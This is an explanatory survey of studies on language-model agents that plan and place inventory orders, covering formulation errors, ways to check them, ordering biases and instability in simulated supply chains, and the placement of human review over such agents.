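The agent at JD.com, which Qi and colleagues described in September 2025, handles broader requests than OptiGuide does. In their example, someone asks it for the computer department's November sales plan. The agent looks up the department's written procedure for such plans and sets three tasks: analyze the department's sales, web traffic and user growth; do the same for the wider market; and write the plan.

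For the first task, the agent writes a database query and then code to analyze the results. It builds the code one step at a time from four operations: filtering rows, transforming columns, grouping and sorting, so a person can inspect the data after each step. After finishing each task, the agent removes it from the list, looks at the result, and adds or reorders tasks if necessary. Once the plan is in use, another agent compares it with daily sales, looks for the causes of any shortfall and suggests corrections.

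The finished plan sets a sales target of about 120 million yuan, 15 percent above "the previous period", and a 150 percent increase in the department's holiday promotion budget to reach it. A planner should ask whether that period is October or last November, which makes a big difference because November includes China's largest online sale. A planner should also ask why the analysis lists competitor activity and marketing investment among the main drivers of sales when the published query retrieves only sales, page views and user counts. Qi and colleagues may have simplified the example, and they don't print the market analysis. But inspecting each filter and grouping wouldn't reveal this problem, because every step could be correct while the conclusion depends on data the agent never retrieved.

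In actual use, the time spent on weekly data processing and analysis fell by about 40 percent. The share of plans that deviated by less than 5 percent rose by 22 percent, and the rate at which JD.com could fill demand from stock rose by about 2 to 3 percent. Qi and colleagues don't give the original share of plans, and it's unclear whether 22 percent is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the share was 50 percent, it could have risen to 61 or 72 percent. They also don't describe a comparison group, so other changes at the company may explain part of the gain, and they don't report how often planners corrected the agent.

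### Questions before the calculation

A system can also question the planner before it calculates anything. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) describes one built for managers of small businesses, who often have no analyst to consult. A language model, GPT-5 mini, talks with the manager and fills in a table of twelve entries, such as storage cost, lead time and the largest possible order. Each entry has a value, a unit and a status. If an entry is missing or two answers conflict, the model asks the manager about it. In one case, the manager of a bike repair shop first indicated that customers leave when an item is out of stock, and later that some wait. The model pointed out the conflict and asked the manager to choose.

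Once the table is complete, ordinary software calculates an ordering rule, for example to order up to 60 units whenever stock falls to 25. Across 70 simulated cases, costs were on average 32 percent lower than when GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both held the conversation and set the rule. Another language model, trained on 1,184 replies from 66 people, played the manager in these cases.

The 32 percent gain is weak evidence that the questions themselves helped. GPT-4o's rules were no better when Duan and colleagues gave it all the correct values directly, so the gain came mainly from the calculation. The questions did at least produce a table good enough to use in that calculation.

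A table can be complete and still misstate what the manager meant. In the published example, the largest order is 20, and its unit is "N/A". If the manager means 20 a month and the software applies it as 20 per order, the table has no empty or conflicting entries, so nothing triggers a clarifying question from the language model.

Some ambiguities become visible only once there is a plan. *ORPilot* finishes its interview before it starts the formulation. In the *OR-License* tests, however, models kept asking for information while they developed and checked their solutions, and for some models these later questions were associated with a higher share of resolved issues.

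### A monthly limit becomes a weekly one

Suppose the wholesaler of dishwasher tablets needs 300 boxes a week for four weeks, or 1,200 in all. Supplier A charges 10 a box and supplier B charges 12. Supplier A's contract allows up to 500 boxes a month, split across the weeks in any way, and supplier B has no limit. The planner writes, "We can get at most 500 units from supplier A. What would it cost if A closed for the first two weeks?"

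She means a monthly limit. With x(A,t) for the number of boxes bought from supplier A in week t, the correct constraint is:

x(A,1) + x(A,2) + x(A,3) + x(A,4) ≤ 500

But the formulation works in weeks, so the language model applies the limit to each one:

x(A,t) ≤ 500 for every week t

This allows up to 2,000 boxes a month. The solver then finds the cheapest plan with and without the closure:

| | Limit of 500 a month (correct) | Limit of 500 a week (as coded) |
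|---|---|---|
| No closure: boxes from A / B | 500 / 700 | 1,200 / 0 |
| No closure: cost | 13,400 | 12,000 |
| Closure: boxes from A / B | 500 / 700 | 600 / 600 |
| Closure: cost | 13,400 | 13,200 |
| Extra cost of the closure | 0 | 1,200 |

The closure would cost nothing, because supplier A can deliver its 500 boxes in the last two weeks. But the planner reads that it would cost 1,200, and she might spend 800 to avoid that loss. If she uses the plan without the closure, she will order 1,200 boxes from a supplier that has to deliver only 500. In both cases the solver found the best plan for the contract terms it was given, but those terms were wrong.

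### Checks that expose the wrong limit

The simplest check is to have the system restate the constraint before the solver runs. The restatement has to come from the code and give the period and the total, such as "at most 500 boxes in each week, so up to 2,000 over the four weeks". Repeating the planner's own words, "at most 500 units from supplier A", would be useless because they fit both versions. A planner who knows the contract would see the error in the restatement, or in a plan that showed the monthly total for each supplier.

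Software can compare the code with a written formulation, but the two can match and still be wrong if the language model misread a limit before writing both. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, used formal logic to find and repair mismatches in the output of Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Afterwards the code matched the formulation in 88 percent of cases, but the answer was correct in only 40 percent.

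The planner could test the code on a case whose answer she already knows. For example, she could remove supplier B and run the plan again. Only 500 of the 1,200 boxes needed would then be available, so the solver should find no plan. The wrong code produces one, at a cost of 12,000. A test month with demand for only 400 boxes would not have revealed the error, because the correct code and the wrong code would both have bought all 400 from supplier A.

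Another method is to change a number and see whether the cost moves in the right direction. *OptiLoop* (2026) gives an example in which this works. A language model misread a description of two warehouses and let them make extra products, which created a free source of supply. The code ran and the plan looked plausible, but the cost moved in the wrong direction when the order target went up.

The weekly limit would pass this kind of test. If the planner raises the limit to 600, the cost should fall or stay the same, and it stays at 12,000. If she lowers the limit to zero, both versions buy everything from supplier B for 14,400. Li and Hai (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. Their tests that vary a single number can't expose the error when one number in a formulation is wrong by a constant factor and the tester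 has no trusted version to compare the formulation with.

Swapping two suppliers' numbers can sometimes reveal a unit error. If the suppliers have the same kinds of prices and limits, exchanging all their numbers should leave the total cost unchanged. If only one supplier's numbers contain a unit error, the swap usually changes the total. Li and Hai took correct formulations of textbook-style problems and made one number ten times too large. Their tests caught 39 percent of these errors and raised no false alarms on the correct formulations. The test was almost always the swap. The tablets example has no suitable pair of suppliers, because supplier B has no limit. Even if both suppliers had limits, a swap would miss the error if the language model had made both limits weekly.

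A second language model that checks the formulation finds more errors but also raises false alarms. In Li and Hai's main comparison, DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 92 percent of the faulty formulations and wrongly rejected 20 percent of the correct ones. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) has one language model describe the solution in words and another look for logical errors in the description. If the checking model has seen only the planner's sentence, it has no basis for rejecting a description such as "Buy all 1,200 boxes from supplier A," which would alarm anyone who knew the contract.

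A missing constraint is even harder to find. With a trusted list of the constraints, Li and Hai's software detected 43 percent of the ones they had deliberately removed. It detected none without the list, because the incomplete formulation was internally consistent. A company that lets planners run their own questions therefore needs to keep a separate list of constraints, written by people who have read the contracts. The entry for supplier A would be 500 boxes per calendar month.

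## Errors language models make when they set orders

A planner can find a wrong supplier limit by reading the contract. A wrong order is harder to spot, because one that is 50 boxes too high can look as reasonable as the right one. Researchers mostly measure language models' ordering errors in simulated businesses, where they know the costs and demand and can calculate a good order.

### Orders pulled toward average demand

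The simplest of these simulations is a one-time order, like the one for the holiday edition of the dishwasher tablets. Operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-8B on it, all now far out of date. The product sold for 12 francs, leftover units were worthless, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

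In one game each unit cost 3 francs, so the critical fractile was 9 / 12 = 0.75 and the best order was 225. In the other each unit cost 9 francs, which lowers the fractile to 3 / 12 = 0.25 and the best order to 75. The models played 15 rounds of each game and received the actual demand and their profit after every round. These were the average orders:

| | Unit cost 3 | Unit cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
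| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| Business students | 177 | 134 |

The students' orders come from an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000. People in this game tend to order too close to average demand, which here is about 150. When units were cheap, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about as well as the students. When units were expensive, all three models ordered more than the average, though they should have ordered half of it. GPT-4 cut its order by only 7 units when the unit cost tripled. Baek and colleagues also found that newer models respond weakly to costs.

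Of these two mistakes, ordering too many expensive units costs far more. With cheap units, ordering 182 instead of 225 lowers the expected profit by about 4 percent. With expensive units, ordering 175 instead of 75 turns an expected profit of about 114 francs into an expected loss of about 84. A planner with little time should therefore check low-margin products first.

The rationales that models wrote to explain their orders were little help. GPT-4o once ordered 230 units when the best order was 75. It wrote that the order was meant to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization", an explanation that would fit an order of 75 just as well.

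Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured the pull toward the average in five models from 2024 and 2025. They express it as an anchor factor, α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

α measures how far orders are pulled from the best order (α = 0) toward average demand (α = 1). For the holiday tablets, average demand is 200 and the best order is 227, so Qwen-2.5-72B's α of 0.7 gives an order of 208. GPT-4.1's α was about 0.4 and GPT-4o's was about 1. DeepSeek-V3's was 1.4, which puts its orders on the opposite side of average demand from the best order. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull toward the average.

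Both studies found ways to reduce the error. A prompt that told the model to reflect before answering cut Qwen's α from 0.7 to about 0.26. When Liu and colleagues supplied the formula for the best order, in a version of the game with demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders came within about one unit of the best ones. GPT-4 missed by up to 14 units, partly because it sometimes calculated the right order and then changed it. In one reply, it wrote that the formula gave 225 but ordered 210 to limit the risk of a surplus. The paper lists this reply under the game with a best order of 75, so either GPT-4 or the paper mixed up the two games. A planner can catch this kind of change because the rationale contains both numbers, but letting ordinary software calculate the order would be safer.

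The two studies found conflicting results on a second error, chasing the latest sales figure. Demand in these games is random from round to round, so last round's figure doesn't help predict the next one. Liu and colleagues counted how often an order moved toward the previous round's demand. After the largest misses, GPT-4o's orders did so in 83 to 100 percent of rounds, compared with 17 to 38 percent for the students. But Zhao and colleagues found less chasing in language models than in people. Both tests included GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

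The choice of measure probably matters. In Liu and colleagues' count, a change of 2 units has the same weight as a change of 50, while Zhao and colleagues used the correlation between each order and the previous demand. It is still unclear how strongly these models chase demand.

### Repeated runs on the same demand

When a company reorders an item every week, each order changes the stock that the company has to allow for in the next one. Business schools teach this with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor each decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, and a factory decides how much to make. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more.

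Players who run short of stock often order again before the first order has arrived. A small rise in customer demand then causes much larger swings in orders at the factory. This growth in order swings up the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put language models in all four roles in a supply chain. The best setup used a small Qwen model, a spending cap and current customer demand data. (The model is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in one table.) Over 20 weeks, this chain's costs averaged 652, 80 percent less than the 3,207 average for 11 teams of Georgia Tech students.

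That comparison makes the models look better because four teams with very high costs raise the students' average, even after the researchers excluded a team with costs of 208,920. The median team's costs were 1,735, and the best team's were 696, almost as low as the models'. GPT-5 mini without any help had costs of 2,142, a third below the students' average but above the median.

The larger problem is that the same setup can give very different results. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times for each setup, with identical customer demand and instructions. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the cost divided by the average cost.

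| Setup | Average cost | Highest of 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen with further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

To describe how this instability spreads, Long and colleagues introduce the term "agent bullwhip". Write q(k,t,r) for the order that company k places in week t of run r, counting companies upward from the retailer. The variance of that order across the runs is

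σ²(k,t) = Varᵣ(q(k,t,r))

Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance between runs in a company's order for a given week, σ²(k,t), grows from one company to the next one up, so that σ²(k,t) > σ²(k−1,t), or from one week to the next at the same company, so that σ²(k,t+1) > σ²(k,t). The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders swing from week to week within one run.

The Qwen chain showed both kinds of growth. Its orders also varied when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand can't have been the cause. A slightly larger order in an early week changes the stock and goods in transit, and therefore the next order, at both that company and its supplier.

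Long and colleagues also calculate a minimum for this growth in a simplified chain, where every company smooths its forecasts and orders up to a target stock. Let λ be the weight that the forecast gives to the latest demand, and θ the number of weeks of demand that the target covers. At each step up the chain, the variance grows at least by the factor

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, Γ is 2.6. Suppose the retailer's target varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 case. A random rise in one week's target raises that week's order and lowers the next week's, so the variance of the retailer's orders is 2. At the factory, three steps up the chain, the variance is at least 2 × 2.6³, or about 35, which is a standard deviation of about 6 cases.

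### What made the orders steadier

Changing the model made the largest difference to cost. In the 20-week game, costs were 70 percent lower with GPT-5 mini than with the older GPT-4o mini, and 82 percent lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with the much larger Llama 3.3. Two older models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

Long and colleagues had the Qwen model answer every ordering question 10 times, and in another test 100 times, and used the most common answer, but orders still varied widely between runs. They conclude that the model has no stable method of ordering and makes systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs or ignoring goods on the way. Such errors can recur across answers, so the most common answer can be wrong too.

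A budget cap works better because it blocks the extreme orders that do the most damage. In the 20-week game, a cap cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent for Qwen. In the longer game, it cut Qwen's costs by 22 percent and more than halved the variation. But the researchers set that cap at twice total customer demand, which a real company would not know in advance. A cap set too low will also block large orders that the company needs.

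Further training gave the lowest costs. Long and colleagues had the Qwen model play many simulated games and adjusted it so that it became more likely to place orders that were followed by lower costs. All four companies used the same model, trained on the games of all four. When they instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Few companies could copy the shared model, since training it requires cost data from the whole chain and a model whose weights the company can change.

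Providing current customer demand data lowered costs for every model tested, by 7 to 38 percent. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but newer models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone.

The wording of the instructions may also matter. Long and colleagues found that costs were 22 percent higher for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent higher for Qwen when they reworded the objective, although they call the effect negligible for the newer models. Some of the difference may be chance, given how much the runs vary.

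### What a single recommendation does not show

A planner normally sees one number and one rationale, so she can't see how much the recommendation varies between runs. If the model recommends 160 boxes of tablets, for example, another run might have recommended 110 or 240 with an equally convincing explanation.

The planner could ask the model for the same order several times, and widely different answers would be a good reason to distrust all of them. But this test shows only how much the answer varies given today's stock. In the Beer Game, some of the variation came from earlier orders. Erratic ordering may have left the wholesaler with a large backlog by week 15, which would make a large order sensible. Each order can look right when the planner reviews it, even though the whole series is expensive. Someone has to simulate the system many times from the same starting point to discover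 that.

Newer small models have the same problem. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna in a similar chain of four companies. In one pair of games, GPT-6 Luna faced identical demand and the same fire at the supplier's plant. The variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first game and 134 times in the second. This small pilot used three demand histories, far too few to rank the models, but the pair shows that a single trial run is weak evidence of how a model will order.

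Amar also found a separate error: some models ordered in bursts. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions and then placed several large orders. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, while customers wanted about 12 each period. Ordering in batches makes sense when each delivery has a fixed cost, but this game had no such cost. Customers still received at least 94 percent of what they ordered in every game, so a planner who watched only customer service would not have noticed the swings in orders that suppliers had to cope with.

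Some of the zeros came from failed calls. In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed because the output reached its length limit, and the software treated each failure as an order of zero. After Amar raised the limit, 7 calls still failed because the model used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and never answered. A planner who sees a zero needs to know whether the model recommended it or failed to answer.

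The fault can also lie in the software around the model. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026) describes a simulation in which a manufacturer orders goods for itself and for a retailer. The manufacturer placed the right combined order, but the code had no step for sending the retailer its share. Stock piled up at the manufacturer while the retailer ran out, and the chain often met less than 5 percent of demand. Dhar presents this as a surprising result of collaboration between AI agents, but the paper attributes it to a flaw in the replenishment logic. The paper does not name the language model. The mistake is still realistic, and a planner who reviewed only the manufacturer's orders would have approved them.

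### Too much stock before a typhoon

Language models are attractive for ordering partly because they can read written warnings, which ordering formulas cannot. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol use such warnings.

The simulated chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. Customers buy 4 units a day on average. The same model runs all four companies, each as a separate agent that sees only its own stock and orders. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a day, and each unit owed to a customer costs 1.

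On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the probability to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent. On day 16, the port authority announces whether the port will close, and a closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. An order takes four days to arrive, so only orders the importer places on days 11 and 12 can get through the port before a closure.

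How much extra should the importer hold? A three-day closure cuts off 3 × 4 = 12 units of supply. With a 50 percent chance of closure, the expected loss is

0.5 × 3 days × 4 units a day = 6 units

As a reference, Joo and colleagues gave an ordering formula the same warnings and had it add a buffer of 6 units to the importer's target stock, or 8.4 when the probability of a closure rose to 70 percent. They also tested other buffer sizes over 1,000 simulated demand histories. The reference buffer was slightly too large, because the savings when the port closed roughly equaled the extra cost when it stayed open. Half the buffer was the best size they tested, and it saved only about 1 percent of the chain's cost. When all four companies added the full buffer, costs rose by about 10 percent, because the wholesaler and the retailer drained the importer's stock just before the port closed.

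So a warning offers this chain little to gain and a lot to lose. Joo and colleagues then ran each language model on 10 of the demand histories, with and without warnings:

| Chain | Extra units ordered, days 11–15, when the update says 70% | Change in expected cost caused by the warnings | Histories with higher costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with reference buffer | 14.0 | −2 | |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17 | 5 of 10 |
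| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +62 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169 | 10 of 10 |

The formula's 14 units are the total extra orders across the whole chain, since the factory also has to make more when the importer orders more. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 ordered 3.3 times as much extra stock as the formula. When the update lowered the probability to 30 percent, it ordered 3.9 times as much, because the chain had already placed most of its extra orders after the first warning and could not cancel them. GPT-6.1 Terra ordered about as much as the formula. The cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but those for the two Claude models almost certainly are not.

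Even when the port closed, the warnings did not save any model's chain money on average. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did worst, also gave the least weight to goods already on order. A model gives these goods full weight if a unit on the way reduces its next order as much as a unit in stock does. Joo and colleagues estimate that Terra, Sol and Opus gave them 47 to 90 percent of full weight, and Sonnet at most 27 percent. People in a 1989 Beer Game experiment gave them 34 percent. The typhoon study did not test whether this low weight caused Sonnet's larger loss.

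When a warning of a 70 percent chance of a port closure proved right, Sonnet, acting as the wholesaler, kept ordering from the importer before and during the closure. The importer couldn't restock, and its backlog tripled. Sonnet, acting as the importer, also ordered more during the closure, although none of those goods could arrive before the port reopened.

A planner would have had trouble spotting this from the rationales. On day 11, the Sonnet retailer wrote that a possible closure "argues for ordering slightly above the mean demand". Over the next five days it ordered only about one extra unit a day. Each increase looks modest, but the four companies together ordered 33 extra units. The retailer does not buy through the port, so a planner who knows the route could reject its increases for that reason alone.

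Joo and colleagues recommend testing an ordering agent on false alarms as well as real closures, because false alarms caused 44 to 90 percent of the losses. They also recommend checking whether the agent orders less when more goods are on the way. A company can run both tests before it lets the agent place orders.

The study covers one product, one kind of warning, one wording of the instructions and only 10 demand histories. It has no human players for comparison, and planners might also overreact to a typhoon warning, perhaps more than a language model does.

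### Which errors remain in newer models

Models now break the rules of these simulations much less often. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did so in more than a quarter of cases, whereas no model in Amar's games had more than 7 of its 288 decisions blocked, excluding failed calls. The ordinary bullwhip effect has also shrunk in at least one setting. Without a typhoon, orders at every company in all four of Joo and colleagues' language-model chains varied less than customer demand. Those models had the demand distribution, which makes ordering easier, but their chains still cost 4 percent (Terra) to 77 percent (Sonnet) more than a chain using the ordering formula.

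It is harder to judge whether newer models still set orders too close to average demand, because the two studies that measured this error used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o could already find the best order when given the formula, so newer models very probably can too, but that doesn't show whether they choose the right order without it.

In tests from 2026, models still placed unstable orders, batched orders needlessly, overreacted to warnings and, in the case of Sonnet 5.5, neglected goods already on the way. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model, and both November studies ran their models at low reasoning effort. The strongest models may well do better, but general ability has so far been a poor guide to ordering performance. Claude Opus 5.5 ordered more unneeded stock than Sonnet 5.5, and the small Qwen model beat GPT-5 mini. Of the five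 models Zhao and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best at one-time orders but produced the worst bullwhip effect in the Beer Game.

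## Where human review is placed, and what each place achieves

A company that lets a language model propose orders can have a planner approve every order or look only at unusual ones. The planner can also give the model instructions every few weeks, approve its limits in advance, or review its orders after the goods arrive. Each of these is a review point, a place in the workflow where a person can inspect, change or stop the model's output.

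| Review point | What the planner sees | What she can change | What she can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every recommendation | Each proposed order and its rationale | That order | Earlier orders already on the way |
| Reviewing exceptions only | Orders or items that software flags | The flagged orders | Unflagged orders, which have gone to the supplier |
| Giving periodic guidance | Stock, sales and recent orders at each pause | Instructions for later orders | Orders the model placed since the last pause |
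| Approving the rules beforehand | Limits, targets and test results | The rules | Bad orders that the rules allowed |
| Auditing afterwards | Past orders and how they turned out | Data, rules or the model, for future orders | Every order in the audit |

Orders are hard to correct once placed. If the wholesaler of dishwasher tablets orders 400 boxes too many, it can cancel only if the supplier agrees. If it orders too few, a second order takes another five weeks to arrive.

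### Approving every order

Amazon started with this arrangement in the 2010s and gradually moved away from it. Its software used machine learning, not a language model. At first, the software predicted how many units to stock in each region and Amazon's buyers made the decision, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz. In 2015 Amazon named the program "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers set targets for the share of decisions that software should make alone.

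The buyers could still override the software, but doing so became harder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), buyers could at first easily raise an order when a brand announced a marketing campaign that wasn't in the software's data. Later, they had to justify every override, and TheWrap adds that some overrides needed a senior manager's approval.

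Asking buyers to explain an override probably stops some careless changes. It also gives busy buyers a reason to let doubtful orders through, so a fall in overrides doesn't prove that the orders have improved. One former buyer told the Los Angeles Times that the software was better at the job. Neither article compares the results of orders that buyers overrode with the results of orders they left alone.

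### Reviewing only the exceptions

*From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) describes exception review at an unnamed consumer goods maker. Five days into a month, orders in the company's eastern region were running more than 5 percent above plan. A monitoring agent also found signs of a competitor stockout and an unplanned promotion. It estimated a more than 80 percent chance of missing the service target within two weeks.

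Other agents then raised the forecast for that region, projected a stockout within 14 days, and compared remedies. The planners received one alert, which recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse and gave the cost, the expected effect on service, and a confidence level. They could approve or refuse the transfer.

The article credits the agents with preventing a stockout, but it doesn't report what customers later bought, so the transfer may have been unnecessary. It also doesn't give the number of false alarms or missed problems. Missed problems are the main weakness of exception review, because the planner has no reason to look at an item without an alert. This company kept its regular planning meetings, which gave people another chance to notice problems the agents had missed.

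A company can set rules in advance for when a person must review a decision, for example by sending every order above 10,000 to a planner. Software can also request a review while it runs, when it detects unusual behavior or rising costs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends using both, but warns that people review less well when requests come too often or leave too little time.

### Guidance, rules and audits

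With periodic guidance, the planner writes a sentence such as "order less once the summer promotion ends", and the language model turns it into a number. She may not see that number until the next pause.

A planner who approves the rules beforehand sets limits such as a maximum order or a monthly budget, and the model orders freely within them. She can test the rules on old data first. Amazon's researchers tested each new forecasting method this way, TheWrap reports, by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing them with what happened under human buyers. But a limit stops only the errors it was designed for. A maximum of 300 boxes blocks an order for 500 but not an order for 250 when the wholesaler needs 100.

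The software company Blue Yonder promotes this kind of review. In *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026), its executives say that operators will set objectives and guardrails and manage agents, and that the company is removing steps a person no longer needs to confirm. A vendor's statements about its own product aren't evidence that removing those steps is safe.

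An audit comes too late to correct the orders it examines, but it can find the cause of a recurring error. A buyer who approves orders one by one could correct the same error every week without finding its cause. When Amazon's forecasts for white socks went wrong, its director of machine learning ordered a review of the data. TheWrap reports that the team found 58,000 color categories, many of them created by misspellings and variant spellings. The forecasts recovered once the team standardized the colors.

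Companies' public statements are often too vague to show which review point they use. Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact* (2026), which promotes the company's supply chain software, quotes a customer praising AI "with humans firmly in the loop", which could describe almost any row of the table. Walmart (2025) wrote that it was still evaluating which actions agents could take alone and which needed human approval.

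Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, propose moving between review points over time, with people first validating what the agents propose and the agents acting alone more often as their accuracy improves. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells planning software, so this is partly a vendor's view too. The proposal is sensible if the company measures accuracy against outcomes. A record of approvals would be much weaker evidence, because planners might approve 98 percent of proposals either because the model is very good or because they have stopped reading the proposals.

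### The formula and the language model on 1,320 cases

None of these accounts compares review points on the same orders. Baek and colleagues made that comparison for three arrangements in February 2026. They first tested the ordering methods without people to find out what a reviewer would have to improve on.

The InventoryBench benchmark has 1,320 cases, each covering one product over 47 or 50 periods. In 720 cases, artificial demand follows one of ten patterns, such as steady demand, a sudden jump or a gradual decline. The other 600 use the weekly sales of 200 H&M fashion products in 2019. Every case starts with no stock and five past demand figures, and customers who find the product out of stock don't come back for it later.

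The cases also differ in costs and lead times. The critical fractile is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or unpredictably. In the unpredictable cases, an order is equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods, or never.

The ordering formula sets a target for stock on the shelf and on the way. With L for the promised lead time:

target = (1 + L) × average demand + z × √(1 + L) × standard deviation of demand

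Here z depends on the critical fractile. It is 0 when the fractile is 0.5 and about 1.64 when it is 0.95. The order quantity is the difference between the target and the current total, up to a cap. The formula weights all past demand figures equally, so it reacts slowly when demand changes.

The score is the profit divided by what the company would earn if it served every customer and never held leftover stock:

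score = profit / (profit per unit × total demand)

A loss counts as 0. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* describes a score of 1 as the upper bound with perfect foresight, but no method can reach it when orders take four periods, because there is nothing to sell at the start. These were the average scores with Gemini 3 Flash:

| Method | All cases | Immediate or four-period delivery, artificial demand | Immediate or four-period delivery, H&M products | Unpredictable delivery |
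|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model estimates demand, formula sets the order | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| Formula recommends, model sets the order | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

(The paper's other averages imply about 0.24, not 0.218, for unpredictable delivery in the third row. The ranking stays the same.)

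Having the model revise the formula's order gave the best overall result, 21 percent above the formula alone. But most of that lead came from the cases with unpredictable delivery. When orders arrived as promised, having the model estimate demand and the formula set the order worked slightly better.

The difference comes from lost orders, which the formula keeps counting as stock on the way, so it orders too little. For one strap top, it recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on the way. Gemini counted only 390 because several shipments were long overdue, and it ordered 210 more.

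The same tendency to look for explanations hurt performance when demand was steady. In one artificial case, demand varied randomly around 100. After three periods with demand of 122, 121 and 145 units, Gemini raised its estimate of average demand to more than 130. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Across all cases with steady demand and reliable delivery, the formula scored 0.802 alone and 0.771 when the model could override it.

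Baek and colleagues measured how strongly the model responded to costs by counting how often a period ended with stock left over, which should happen more often when shortages are expensive. As the critical fractile rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of such periods rose from 47 to 60 percent for the formula but only from 74 to 76 percent for the model alone.

Holding that much stock is expensive when the fractile is low and deliveries are slow. With a fractile of 0.5 and a four-period lead time, the model alone scored an average of about 0.05 on the artificial cases, while the formula scored 0.27. With a fractile of 0.95, both averaged 0.78. These averages probably overstate the model's performance, because the score counts every loss as 0.

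The results also depend on the model. The two combined methods ranked the same way with Grok 4.1 Fast as with Gemini, and Grok scored 0.514 when it revised the formula's order. GPT-5 mini scored 0.461 with the formula's recommendation and 0.460 without it, apparently because it mostly ignored the recommendation. All three models are older and weaker than the best ones in use in December 2026.

### Students with the final say

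For the second part of the study, Baek and colleagues turned the task into a web game and had 69 students play it in class. The game used three H&M products: swimwear, blazers and trousers. Swimwear orders arrived immediately, and blazers arrived after one period. Trousers also took one period, but a quarter of the orders never came. Each student was to play all three products, each randomly paired with a different arrangement. Some didn't finish, which left 187 games.

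In one arrangement, the student saw the formula's recommendation and set the order. In another, the student also saw the language model's recommendation and rationale before setting the order. In the last, the model placed the orders, and the student could write guidance every four periods.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula recommends, student decides | 0.466 |
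| Formula and model recommend, student decides | 0.534 |
| Model decides, student gives guidance | 0.464 |
| Model revises the formula's order, no student | 0.482 |

Students who had the final say over the model's order did best, and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the model's advice added about 0.07 to the score, after allowing for differences between students and products. The researchers registered their hypotheses before the experiment, so they couldn't pick a favorable comparison afterwards.

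Guidance did not help. The model's average with guidance was slightly below its average without any student, although that gap may be chance. The students' messages were often sensible, such as telling the model to stock fewer blazers in summer or to ignore the trousers supposedly in transit. But a message like "make way more generous orders" leaves the model to choose the amount, and the student couldn't correct the choice for another four periods. Baek and colleagues note that a better model or more frequent guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

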